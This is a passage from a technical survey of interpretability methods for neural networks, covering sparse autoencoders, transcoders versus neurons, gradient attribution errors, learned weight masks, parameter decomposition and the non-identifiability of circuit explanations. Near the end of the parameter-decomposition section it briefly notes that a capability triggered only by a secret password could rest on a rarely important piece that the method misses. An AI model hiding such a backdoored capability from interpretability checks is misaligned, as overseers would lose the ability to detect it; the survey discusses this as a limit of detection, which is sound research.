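In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes by moving entries between them, a procedure they call stitching. If adding an entry from a larger SAE improves a smaller SAE's reconstruction, the entry probably supplies information that the smaller one lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE probably already represented that information, which is now included twice. In GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 entries in one SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE with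 768 entries. One of these responded to "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Part of the smaller SAE's error therefore came from features it lacked.

Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their entries are not necessarily more basic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six entries, one per colour and one per shape, and use two to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine entries, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-entry dictionary even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

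To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE approximated each direction using about four of its own 2,304 entries. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into entries related to science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's components, a language model picked the original entry out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

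A related failure, *absorption*, can make removal incomplete. An SAE may have one entry for words beginning with L and another for "lion". On the word "lion", the second entry can activate without the first, because using one entry is sparser than using two. Ablating the entry for L would then leave the information about the first letter of "lion" in place. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, reduced one measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less of the variance.

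### Reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less pessimistic account of the differences between runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. For every entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if in at most 5%.

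About 52% of the entries were stable and 10% were unstable. Turning off a random sample of stable entries harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than turning off four times as many unstable ones, even after accounting for unstable entries being active less often. Unstable entries also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation and word fragments.

Although the unstable directions changed from run to run, they occupied similar subspaces. The main directions of the unstable set in one SAE accounted well for the unstable sets in the others. This would happen if several features lay in a shared plane and each SAE learned different axes for it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. Their SAEs consistently found 80 separate features but not the individual directions of another 20 that shared a plane.

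For a safety claim, such a subspace may therefore be a better unit than any single entry. But the subspaces in GPT-2 were large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's total, so finding one would not locate a feature very precisely.

The type of SAE affects stability, and the most stable type leaves more of the activations unexplained.

| Type of SAE | Average active entries | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
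|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a size penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

One way to avoid this trade-off is to pool entries from several runs, keep the most reproducible ones and briefly train the resulting dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained nearly the usual explained variance this way, but they had to train several SAEs first.

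### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Plausible descriptions are weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of dictionary entries, then scored each description by how well it helped a model recognise the tokens that activated the entry. The scores for the trained and random versions were similar in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and further apart in smaller models.

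The entries themselves did differ. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. SAEs can find simple features of the text even when the network has learned nothing, and the usual description scores do not separate these from more abstract features. Reproducibility is a better test, because when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable entries fell sharply, although descriptions could still score well.

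Shi and colleagues ran a complementary check, using a trained network but keeping parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about as well in a test of editing facts. But they did much worse at controlling GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit by changing a few entries. Learned directions therefore seem to matter for some interventions, even though the two kinds of SAE get similar results on popular scores.

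### The case for neurons

Given these problems, dictionaries may not improve on the neurons that the network already has. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons, and they changed the comparison in two ways.

Using the activations inside the MLP instead of its output made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The nonlinear function acts on each internal neuron separately, which encourages computation to align with individual neurons. Each coordinate of the MLP's output is a mixture of those neurons, and nothing similar encourages computation to align with these coordinates.

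They also replaced Integrated Gradients, the usual method for scoring each neuron's importance, with RelP. Integrated Gradients averages a derivative over several points between the neuron's activation on the original prompt and its activation on a contrasting one. RelP treats the network's nonlinear steps as linear for the current input and needs only one derivative calculation. They used this approximation only to choose the neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

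The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 to test it. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference that remains when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average, and *completeness* is the share that remains when the circuit itself is fixed instead. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to both scores, matching circuits built from SAEs. The SAE circuits could also include the reconstruction error as a node, while neuron circuits have no such error.

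The other main test asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, and changing any group except the one for "state" altered the top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

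This shows that a few neurons can control a behaviour. The groups are less convincing as a division of the computation, because the researchers chose 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and left out more than 200 others.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder entries are close copies of neurons. They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for entries whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such entries made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all activity.

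These copies were also the most reproducible entries. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with different random seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 entries, about 9,800 reappeared in the other run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million entries, only 22,000 reappeared. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if we count each one once for positive and once for negative activations.

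One test of whether the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the MLP compared how their outputs respond to small changes in input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron copies alone scored about the same, while all the other entries together scored about 0.05. In a separate test on addition in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating copies of known arithmetic neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

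The number of transcoder entries that resemble neurons depends partly on how the transcoder is trained. In the TopK transcoders, many entries that did not match neurons stayed close to their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder at neuron directions instead, the share of entries at least moderately similar to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction quality.

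### What dictionaries add

The best defense of dictionaries is that neurons are too coarse for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they chose the transcoder entry and the neuron that best detected it, then checked what activated each most strongly. The transcoder entry responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases. The neuron almost never did, even though its activity could distinguish texts containing the phrase from other texts.

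Neurons also look more interpretable when researchers examine only their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were then about as consistent in meaning as transcoder entries, but less consistent across the full range of activation. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into entries that responded specifically to red.

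People also find dictionary features easier to recognise than neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this with 481 participants, using two image classifiers. Participants had to find the common pattern in images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary feature, then recognise it in new images. They did consistently better with dictionary features, especially in deeper layers.

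These results show that dictionaries can separate concepts that neurons mix, but they do not show that the network treats each concept as a separate unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents the phrase and colour features. The choice between dictionary entries and neurons therefore depends on the purpose. Dictionary entries may be better for detecting a narrow concept, while a neuron is certainly part of the network's own computation, although ablating it may disturb other functions.

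### Grouping features into lobes

A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries is too long to study one entry at a time, so researchers have begun grouping the entries. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and used an SAE with about 16,000 entries, from the middle of the model, to record which entries were active in each block of 256 tokens.

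They measured how strongly two entries go together with the phi coefficient,

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁ n₀ m₁ m₀).

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both entries are active, n₀₀ the number in which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The first entry is active in n₁ blocks and inactive in n₀, and the second is active in m₁ and inactive in m₀. If two entries are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, both would be active in about 10 by chance, which gives φ = 0. If both are active in 50, φ is about 0.44. Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering, the method that Filan and colleagues used on neurons, with these coefficients in place of connection weights.

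With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one mainly for dialogue and short messages and another mainly for scientific papers. The lobes also occupied different regions of activation space, although the clustering did not use the entries' directions. On two measures, the match between lobes and directions was 74 and 954 standard deviations better than a random baseline.

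Those figures rule out chance, but they don't show how separate the lobes are. A block of 256 tokens is long enough to contain many unrelated computations, so entries can share a lobe simply because they are active in the same kinds of document. Li and colleagues did not ablate the lobes. They question whether there is a single right scale for grouping features, since individual features split as dictionaries grow.

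Grouping dictionary entries into lobes restores a hard partition, this time of the entries, because each entry belongs to exactly one lobe. But the directions still overlap. In the three-feature network, one lobe could contain feature 1 and another could contain features 2 and 3. The directions of features 2 and 3 together span the whole plane, so projecting out the second lobe would also delete feature 1.

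## Soft attribution and parameter decomposition

Sorting dictionary entries into lobes requires a yes-or-no decision about every entry. Soft attribution uses graded scores instead. Scores based on gradients take the least compute. More recent methods split the network's weights into pieces and train a second network to predict which pieces are needed to process each input.

### Activation times gradient

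The simplest score multiplies a unit's activation h by the gradient, or derivative, of some measure M of the output:

score = h × ∂M/∂h.

Shilov and colleagues estimated the effect of switching a neuron off from the size of this score, with the log-probability of the next token as M. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all units, whereas ablation requires a separate run for each one. *Attribution patching* replaces h with the difference between the unit's activations on two inputs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses this version and explains that a neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two inputs and its response affects the output.

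The estimate is exact when M changes linearly with h. But many functions in a network flatten out, and where they do, the gradient can be zero even though a large change in h would change M. For example, M = min(h₁ + h₂, 1) rises with the sum of two activations until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1.

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | Score of unit 1 | Loss from ablating unit 1 | Loss from ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
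| Below the limit | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Saturated | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backed up | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the saturated case, unit 1 is responsible for the whole output but scores 0. In the backed-up case it also scores 0, and ablating it alone doesn't reveal its role either.

Attention saturates in the same way. The softmax function turns a head's attention scores into weights that add up to 1. If two positions have scores of 10 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.99995. Lowering the first score to 0 would cut its weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0005. *AtP* (2024) reports many false negatives from saturated attention, especially among queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its scores. To fix this, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

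Attention can also have backups. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example with three positions that have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs the weighted sum, which is 1. If the first position's attention score falls, its weight moves to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Both the gradient and the single intervention therefore give an attribution score of zero.

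Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to the response of the network downstream of the unit. If the activation changes by δ, the change in M is

∂M/∂h × δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder,

where H contains the second derivatives of M, which measure how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang calculate the second as well, which takes one more backward pass, and treat a score as unreliable when the second term is large compared with the first. A cheaper correction based only on the neuron's own activation function made matters worse, with errors above 750%. For large changes in activation, they divide the change into steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

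In the saturated case above, the second derivative is also zero, so a single correction leaves the score at 0. Taking five steps from 3 down to 0 would raise the score to 0.6, because the last step starts below the limit. Adding steps would not help in the backed-up case, where the true effect of ablating unit 1 alone is zero.

### Ablating several units together

Finding backups requires removing more than one unit at a time. The *interaction* between two units is the loss from ablating both, minus the losses from ablating each alone. In the backed-up case it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For larger sets, the joint effect is the sum of all the single effects, pairwise interactions, three-way interactions and so on, which comes to over a million terms for a set of 20 units.

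Gong and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small with a two-stage measurement that avoids listing the interactions between heads. They prove that the change in a head's ablation effect after the main heads are removed equals the sum of its interactions of every order with those heads. Identifying the backups depends on removing the right heads first. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, their score for identifying the backups fell from about 0.94 to 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

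Gradients can also find these backups. Gong and colleagues computed a gradient score with the main heads present and again with them removed, then took the difference. This difference scored 0.938, almost as high as their ablation method. The main problem for this circuit was therefore relying on the intact network alone, not using gradients.

### What a cut-off leaves out

Using a cut-off to turn graded scores into a list of units can leave out much of a behaviour. Suppose 20 units contribute 3% each to a behaviour and another 400 contribute 0.1% each. A threshold of 1% would list only the 20 units, which account for 60% of the behaviour, and omit the 400 that account for the other 40%. If the contributions are additive, ablating the listed units would leave 40% of the behaviour.

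Readers would not know that a list of the 20 units leaves something out unless it also stated that the units cover 60% of the effect. Even a list whose scores add up to 100% may be incomplete, because units that back one another up can all score zero.

### Learned masks over weights

Researchers can also search directly for a set of weights that performs a task together. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed an early method for doing this:

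1. Train a network normally and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a target task, such as only the additions from a dataset of additions and multiplications.
3. Give every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
4. Train only these probabilities, rewarding correct answers on the target task and penalising high probabilities.
5. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half.

At every training step, each weight is either fully on or fully off. Intermediate values could rescale the weights, creating a function that the original network did not compute. The masks for two tasks may share weights, so the method produces overlapping assignments.

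In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues had networks compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. They trained a mask on a + b, then inverted it, removing every weight it had kept and restoring every weight it had removed. Guessing would give 1% accuracy.

| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
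| Feedforward | All other weights | 20% | 94% |
| Recurrent | Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Recurrent | All other weights | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights, although one adder could have computed both sums. In the recurrent network, the weights selected by the mask for a + b were both necessary and sufficient for computing it. In the feedforward network, the selected weights were sufficient, but removing them left an average accuracy of 20%, with wide variation between runs, so some ability to compute a + b remained in the other weights.

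A different experiment used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication. The two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. When the feedforward network had only the weights from the addition mask, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

These masks describe a whole dataset, so they don't show which weights matter on a particular input. They also treat each weight as a unit, even though one weight can take part in several computations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objects that mask training never tests what happens if some of the discarded weights stay partly on, which should make no difference if those weights are irrelevant.

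### Splitting weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition represents the weights as a sum of pieces, and several pieces can contribute to the same weight. The simplest kind of piece is a rank-1 matrix, u vᵀ. Given an input x, it computes the single number vᵀx, which depends only on the part of x along v, and adds that multiple of u to the output.

The earlier network that stored three features in two neurons shows how this works. Its weight matrix is

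| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | √3/2 | −√3/2 |

This matrix is the sum of three rank-1 pieces, each containing one of its columns and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, would give at most two pieces because the matrix has only two rows.

Deleting the piece for f₁ stops the network from writing feature 1 and leaves the other two features unchanged, whereas projecting feature 1's direction out of the activations reduced their readings to 0.75. Deletion doesn't affect the other features because the three inputs arrive separately. If the inputs were already in superposition, the pieces might have to read overlapping directions, and deleting one could disturb the other features, as projection did.

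*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. The method aims to split a network's weights into a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed for any given input. A component is simple if it has low rank and spans few layers. For each batch of inputs, the method uses gradients to score the components, then trains the highest-scoring ones to reproduce the network's output without the rest.

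They tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. In one that stored five features in two dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. In another that computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, the method found components for the individual functions, although some also handled part of a second function.

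The method was hard to scale. Every component was as large as the whole network, and the researchers had to choose in advance how many components to keep. It also inherited the weaknesses of gradient scores.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems in June 2025. They used rank-1 pieces, each confined to a single weight matrix, and replaced the gradient score with a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1, which small trained networks predict for each piece and input. At g = 1 the piece must stay fully on, and at g = 0 it should be possible to remove any amount of it. Training multiplies each piece by

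m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 0.3 therefore gets a multiplier between 0.3 and 1. The network with these multipliers must reproduce the original output, while a penalty pushes every importance towards 0.

This version uses four training losses. One pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights, two compare the network's outputs with the original outputs when multipliers are applied to all the matrices at once or to one layer at a time, and the last penalizes high importances. Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms in all their toy networks, including two networks on which the earlier method had failed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the approach to small transformers.

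### Why every combination must be removable

Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once and checking that the output stays the same can miss pieces that matter, because two pieces may cancel. If piece A adds 5 to an output and piece B subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged. The table compares this pair with a redundant pair, in which either piece alone can produce an output of 1.

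| Pieces removed | Output, cancelling pair | Output, redundant pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| A | −5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing both pieces at once makes the cancelling pair look unimportant, while removing them one at a time makes the redundant pair look unimportant. Testing every combination avoids both mistakes. This test counts both members of the cancelling pair as important, because neither can be removed while the other stays. It also shows that at least one piece of the redundant pair must stay, but does not determine which.

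The requirement also rules out a trivial decomposition. Without it, a method could create a separate piece for each training text that reproduces the network's output on that text, and mark all other pieces as unimportant. The pieces would form a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the network works. The requirement prevents this because the other pieces must be free to stay on in any combination, and they would interfere with one another.

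With thousands of pieces, nobody can test every combination, and random multipliers are a weak substitute. If a network had 10,000 removable pieces, half adding 0.001 to an output and half subtracting 0.001, random multipliers would typically shift the output by about 0.03. Removing only the pieces that subtract would shift it by 5.

### The adversarial method and its five losses

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from April 2026, introduced *adversarial parameter decomposition*, which searches for the most damaging multipliers. The search follows the gradient to make the error as large as possible, but it can only turn a piece down as far as its importance allows. Training combines five losses:

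- **Adversarial reconstruction** is the difference between the original predictions and the predictions under the most damaging multipliers found.
- **Stochastic reconstruction** is the same difference under random multipliers.
- **Importance minimality** adds up gᵖ over all pieces and positions. The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the pieces in use.
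- **Frequency minimality** charges extra for pieces that are important often.
- **The remainder penalty** shrinks the difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its pieces. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so it must be removable too.

Frequency minimality favors splitting pieces that serve unrelated functions. It multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + the piece's total gᵖ over the batch). A piece with an importance of 1 at eight positions has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Splitting it into two pieces, each with an importance of 1 at four of those positions, lowers the total penalty to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6. The importance minimality penalty would be 8 in both cases.

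Complete robustness to the adversary may be too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, inactive features can leave small amounts of interference that normally cancel, like the 10,000 pieces above, but an adversary could make them all add up. The researchers therefore made the search use the same multipliers for every text in a batch, so that it tends to find flaws that recur across texts rather than flaws specific to one. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

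### Results on a small language model

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces across its 24 weight matrices. Of these pieces, 9,972 remained live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. About 205 pieces, or 2.1% of the live ones, had an importance above 0 at any one position in the text.

The next table gives the prediction loss with different multipliers and the share of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

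| Multipliers | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on, no remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if g is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if g is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| 1 if g is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of the improvement from the last 88% of training. The pieces with an importance of 0 must therefore contribute something together, like the 400 small units in the cut-off example. Their contribution could include a capability that the model acquired late in training.

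The adversarial results are worse. After 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing only supposedly unimportant pieces can make the model far worse than guessing. The researchers think much greater robustness is achievable.

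Many of the pieces nevertheless have recognisable roles. One query piece in the second layer is strongly active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes before the verb, as in "there is", and usually not in "she is". This is because a query affects attention only if it matches a key. Activity alone would therefore be a misleading guide to when the piece is important.

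Pieces in the attention layers usually span several heads. In the second layer, for example, attention to the previous token depends heavily on one query piece, which has substantial weights in several heads, not only in the one that attends mainly to the previous token. Ablating this piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query piece made no noticeable difference.

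The researchers also edited a piece by hand to change which emoticons the model predicted. The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method using 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers say they cherry-picked this case because few pieces seemed to be involved in predicting emoticons.

### Comparison with transcoders

To compare the method with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once. When each method was trained in its usual way, parameter decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active elements. Part of this advantage came from the training objective. Transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output, while parameter decomposition learns to match the model's final predictions.

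When the researchers also trained transcoders on the final predictions, parameter decomposition lost its advantage. In one setting, the best transcoders with 16 active entries per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for parameter decomposition. But the transcoders depended on the kind of activations they were trained on. Some had learned from the original model's activations, and others from activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. When each group was tested on the other kind, the increase in loss grew to between 1.6 and 3.5. For parameter decomposition, it stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all the tests, which suggests that the method relies less on compensating for particular errors.

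It also appears to avoid feature splitting. Across an eightfold range in the number of available pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder entries in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. The pieces themselves were less stable. Between runs with different random seeds, the best-matching pieces had an average similarity of only 0.28. The directions that the pieces read and write matched better, at about 0.5, but still less well than the output directions of ordinary transcoders, at 0.81.

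### Tests on larger models

A model with 67 million parameters is small by current standards, and the first results on larger ones are discouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the adversarial method to one weight matrix in each of three models. They showed a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The language model succeeded 37% of the time for pieces from GPT-2 small, but only 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring low importances, which had helped on the 67-million-parameter model, did not raise the results for the two larger models much above chance.

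Cao and colleagues also tried to change chosen features by deleting the pieces that affected them most. With the adversarial method, this was no more targeted than deleting random pieces. They attribute the failure partly to training on the final output, which gives a weak signal about a matrix deep inside a large model.

Their alternative ties each piece to a feature in the activations. A single sparse code must both reconstruct the activations, as in an SAE, and determine which pieces are active. The active pieces must then reproduce the matrix's output. On Qwen-3-8B, the success rate in the odd-one-out test rose to 57%, and edits aimed at one feature were 6.7 times as well targeted as random ones. Even so, these edits changed the other features far more than the chosen one.

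This comparison doesn't settle which method gives a truer account of the network. Cao and colleagues measured the edits with SAE features, which have their own problems, and studied single matrices, although the adversarial method is meant for whole models. They also left out the losses that encourage pieces to remain separable when ablated independently, because these generally made their results worse. Their pieces are easier to interpret, but without those losses their method lacks the main safeguard against cancelling pairs.

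### What parameter decomposition assumes

All three versions of parameter decomposition assume that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms on each input. The figure of 205 pieces per position is not independent evidence for this, because the training penalises every importance above 0. If a behaviour depended on hundreds of small contributions, the penalty would tend to remove them from the description. The strength of the penalty therefore acts as a cut-off, and one drawback of this cut-off is the increase in loss.

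They also assume that simple pieces correspond to single mechanisms. A rank-1 matrix is mathematically simple, but it can combine several computations. Some pieces found by the adversarial method seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the number they read was positive or negative. Conversely, one mechanism may need several pieces in different matrices. The researchers can group such pieces, but their method considers only pieces that are important at the same position, so it can miss mechanisms that work across positions. They acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a computation is.

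Even a correct list of pieces would not fully explain a computation, because it would not show how the pieces work together. The researchers went back to gradient scores to trace how one piece influences another, but they note that these scores can underestimate effects that pass through saturated attention.

The importance scores must also hold beyond the data used to learn them. In the adversarial method, they come from an eight-layer transformer with about 400 million weights in its layers, roughly six times as many as the entire model it describes. Nobody has fully explained that network either, and its predictions may be wrong on unfamiliar text. Rare behaviours are a particular problem because a piece that is essential at one position in two million has an average importance of 0.0000005, which is below the threshold for a live piece. A capability that appears only after a secret password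 could depend on such a piece.

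## Whether evidence can single out one decomposition

Retraining a sparse autoencoder or a parameter decomposition with a different random seed produces a partly different set of parts, and both sets can pass the same tests. Better training might remove some of this variation, but the tests may also be too weak to pick out one answer. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks, defining identifiability to mean that only one explanation of a given behaviour passes a given set of tests.

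### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to specify which logic gates the network used to compute XOR and where each gate was.

One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then searched for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543.

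One circuit can be interpreted in two ways. For example, let neuron 1 be ReLU(A + B), neuron 2 be ReLU(A + B − 0.5), and the output be 3 × neuron 1 − 4 × neuron 2.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To read a neuron as a gate, we choose a cut-off and count any activation above it as 1. If neuron 1's cut-off is 0.5 and neuron 2's is 1, neuron 1 is OR and neuron 2 is AND. If the cut-offs are instead 1.5 and 0.25, neuron 1 is AND and neuron 2 is OR. In both cases the output is "OR and not AND", which is correct for all four inputs.

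An interchange intervention can distinguish between these readings. If both inputs are 0 but neuron 1 is given the activation of 1 that it has when one input is 1, the output rises to 3. This fits the reading in which neuron 1 is OR, because OR is on and AND is off. If neuron 1 were AND, an activation of 1 would be below its cut-off, and the output should not have changed.

The other strategy, which uses this stricter test, starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for neurons that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm's intermediate steps would. Méloux and colleagues still found 159 ways of matching the steps of just two candidate algorithms to neurons, each of which predicted the result of every intervention. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas passed the test. One was "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and its "A or B" step could be matched to either of two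 neurons, so the test could not establish which one computes "A or B".

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

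Some of these circuits may differ only trivially. The circuit test checks sufficiency, so a circuit that passes can still pass with an idle connection added. But choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra node.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A network with less spare capacity may therefore have fewer explanations. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

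### Different circuits that do the same job

Language models are far too large for an exhaustive search, but researchers can run a circuit search repeatedly and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must predict D. They made one dataset from each of four word-frequency bands and a fifth from a mixture.

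The units in this study are the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The search tests each connection and drops it if removing it barely changes the prediction. Three runs per dataset and model produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits for the same word-frequency band shared on average 38.5% of the connections found in either, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and the circuits for rarer words were also larger. A researcher who compared only the lists of connections might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

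To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five datasets and added those found for only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other datasets by 81% to 97% as much as on the dataset they were found for. In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five datasets were enough to reach nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy.

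Removing any one of the 75 circuits from the model reduced accuracy to almost zero, probably because the circuits share a core and removing one removes that core. Circuits with few connections in common can therefore all pass tests of sufficiency and necessity.

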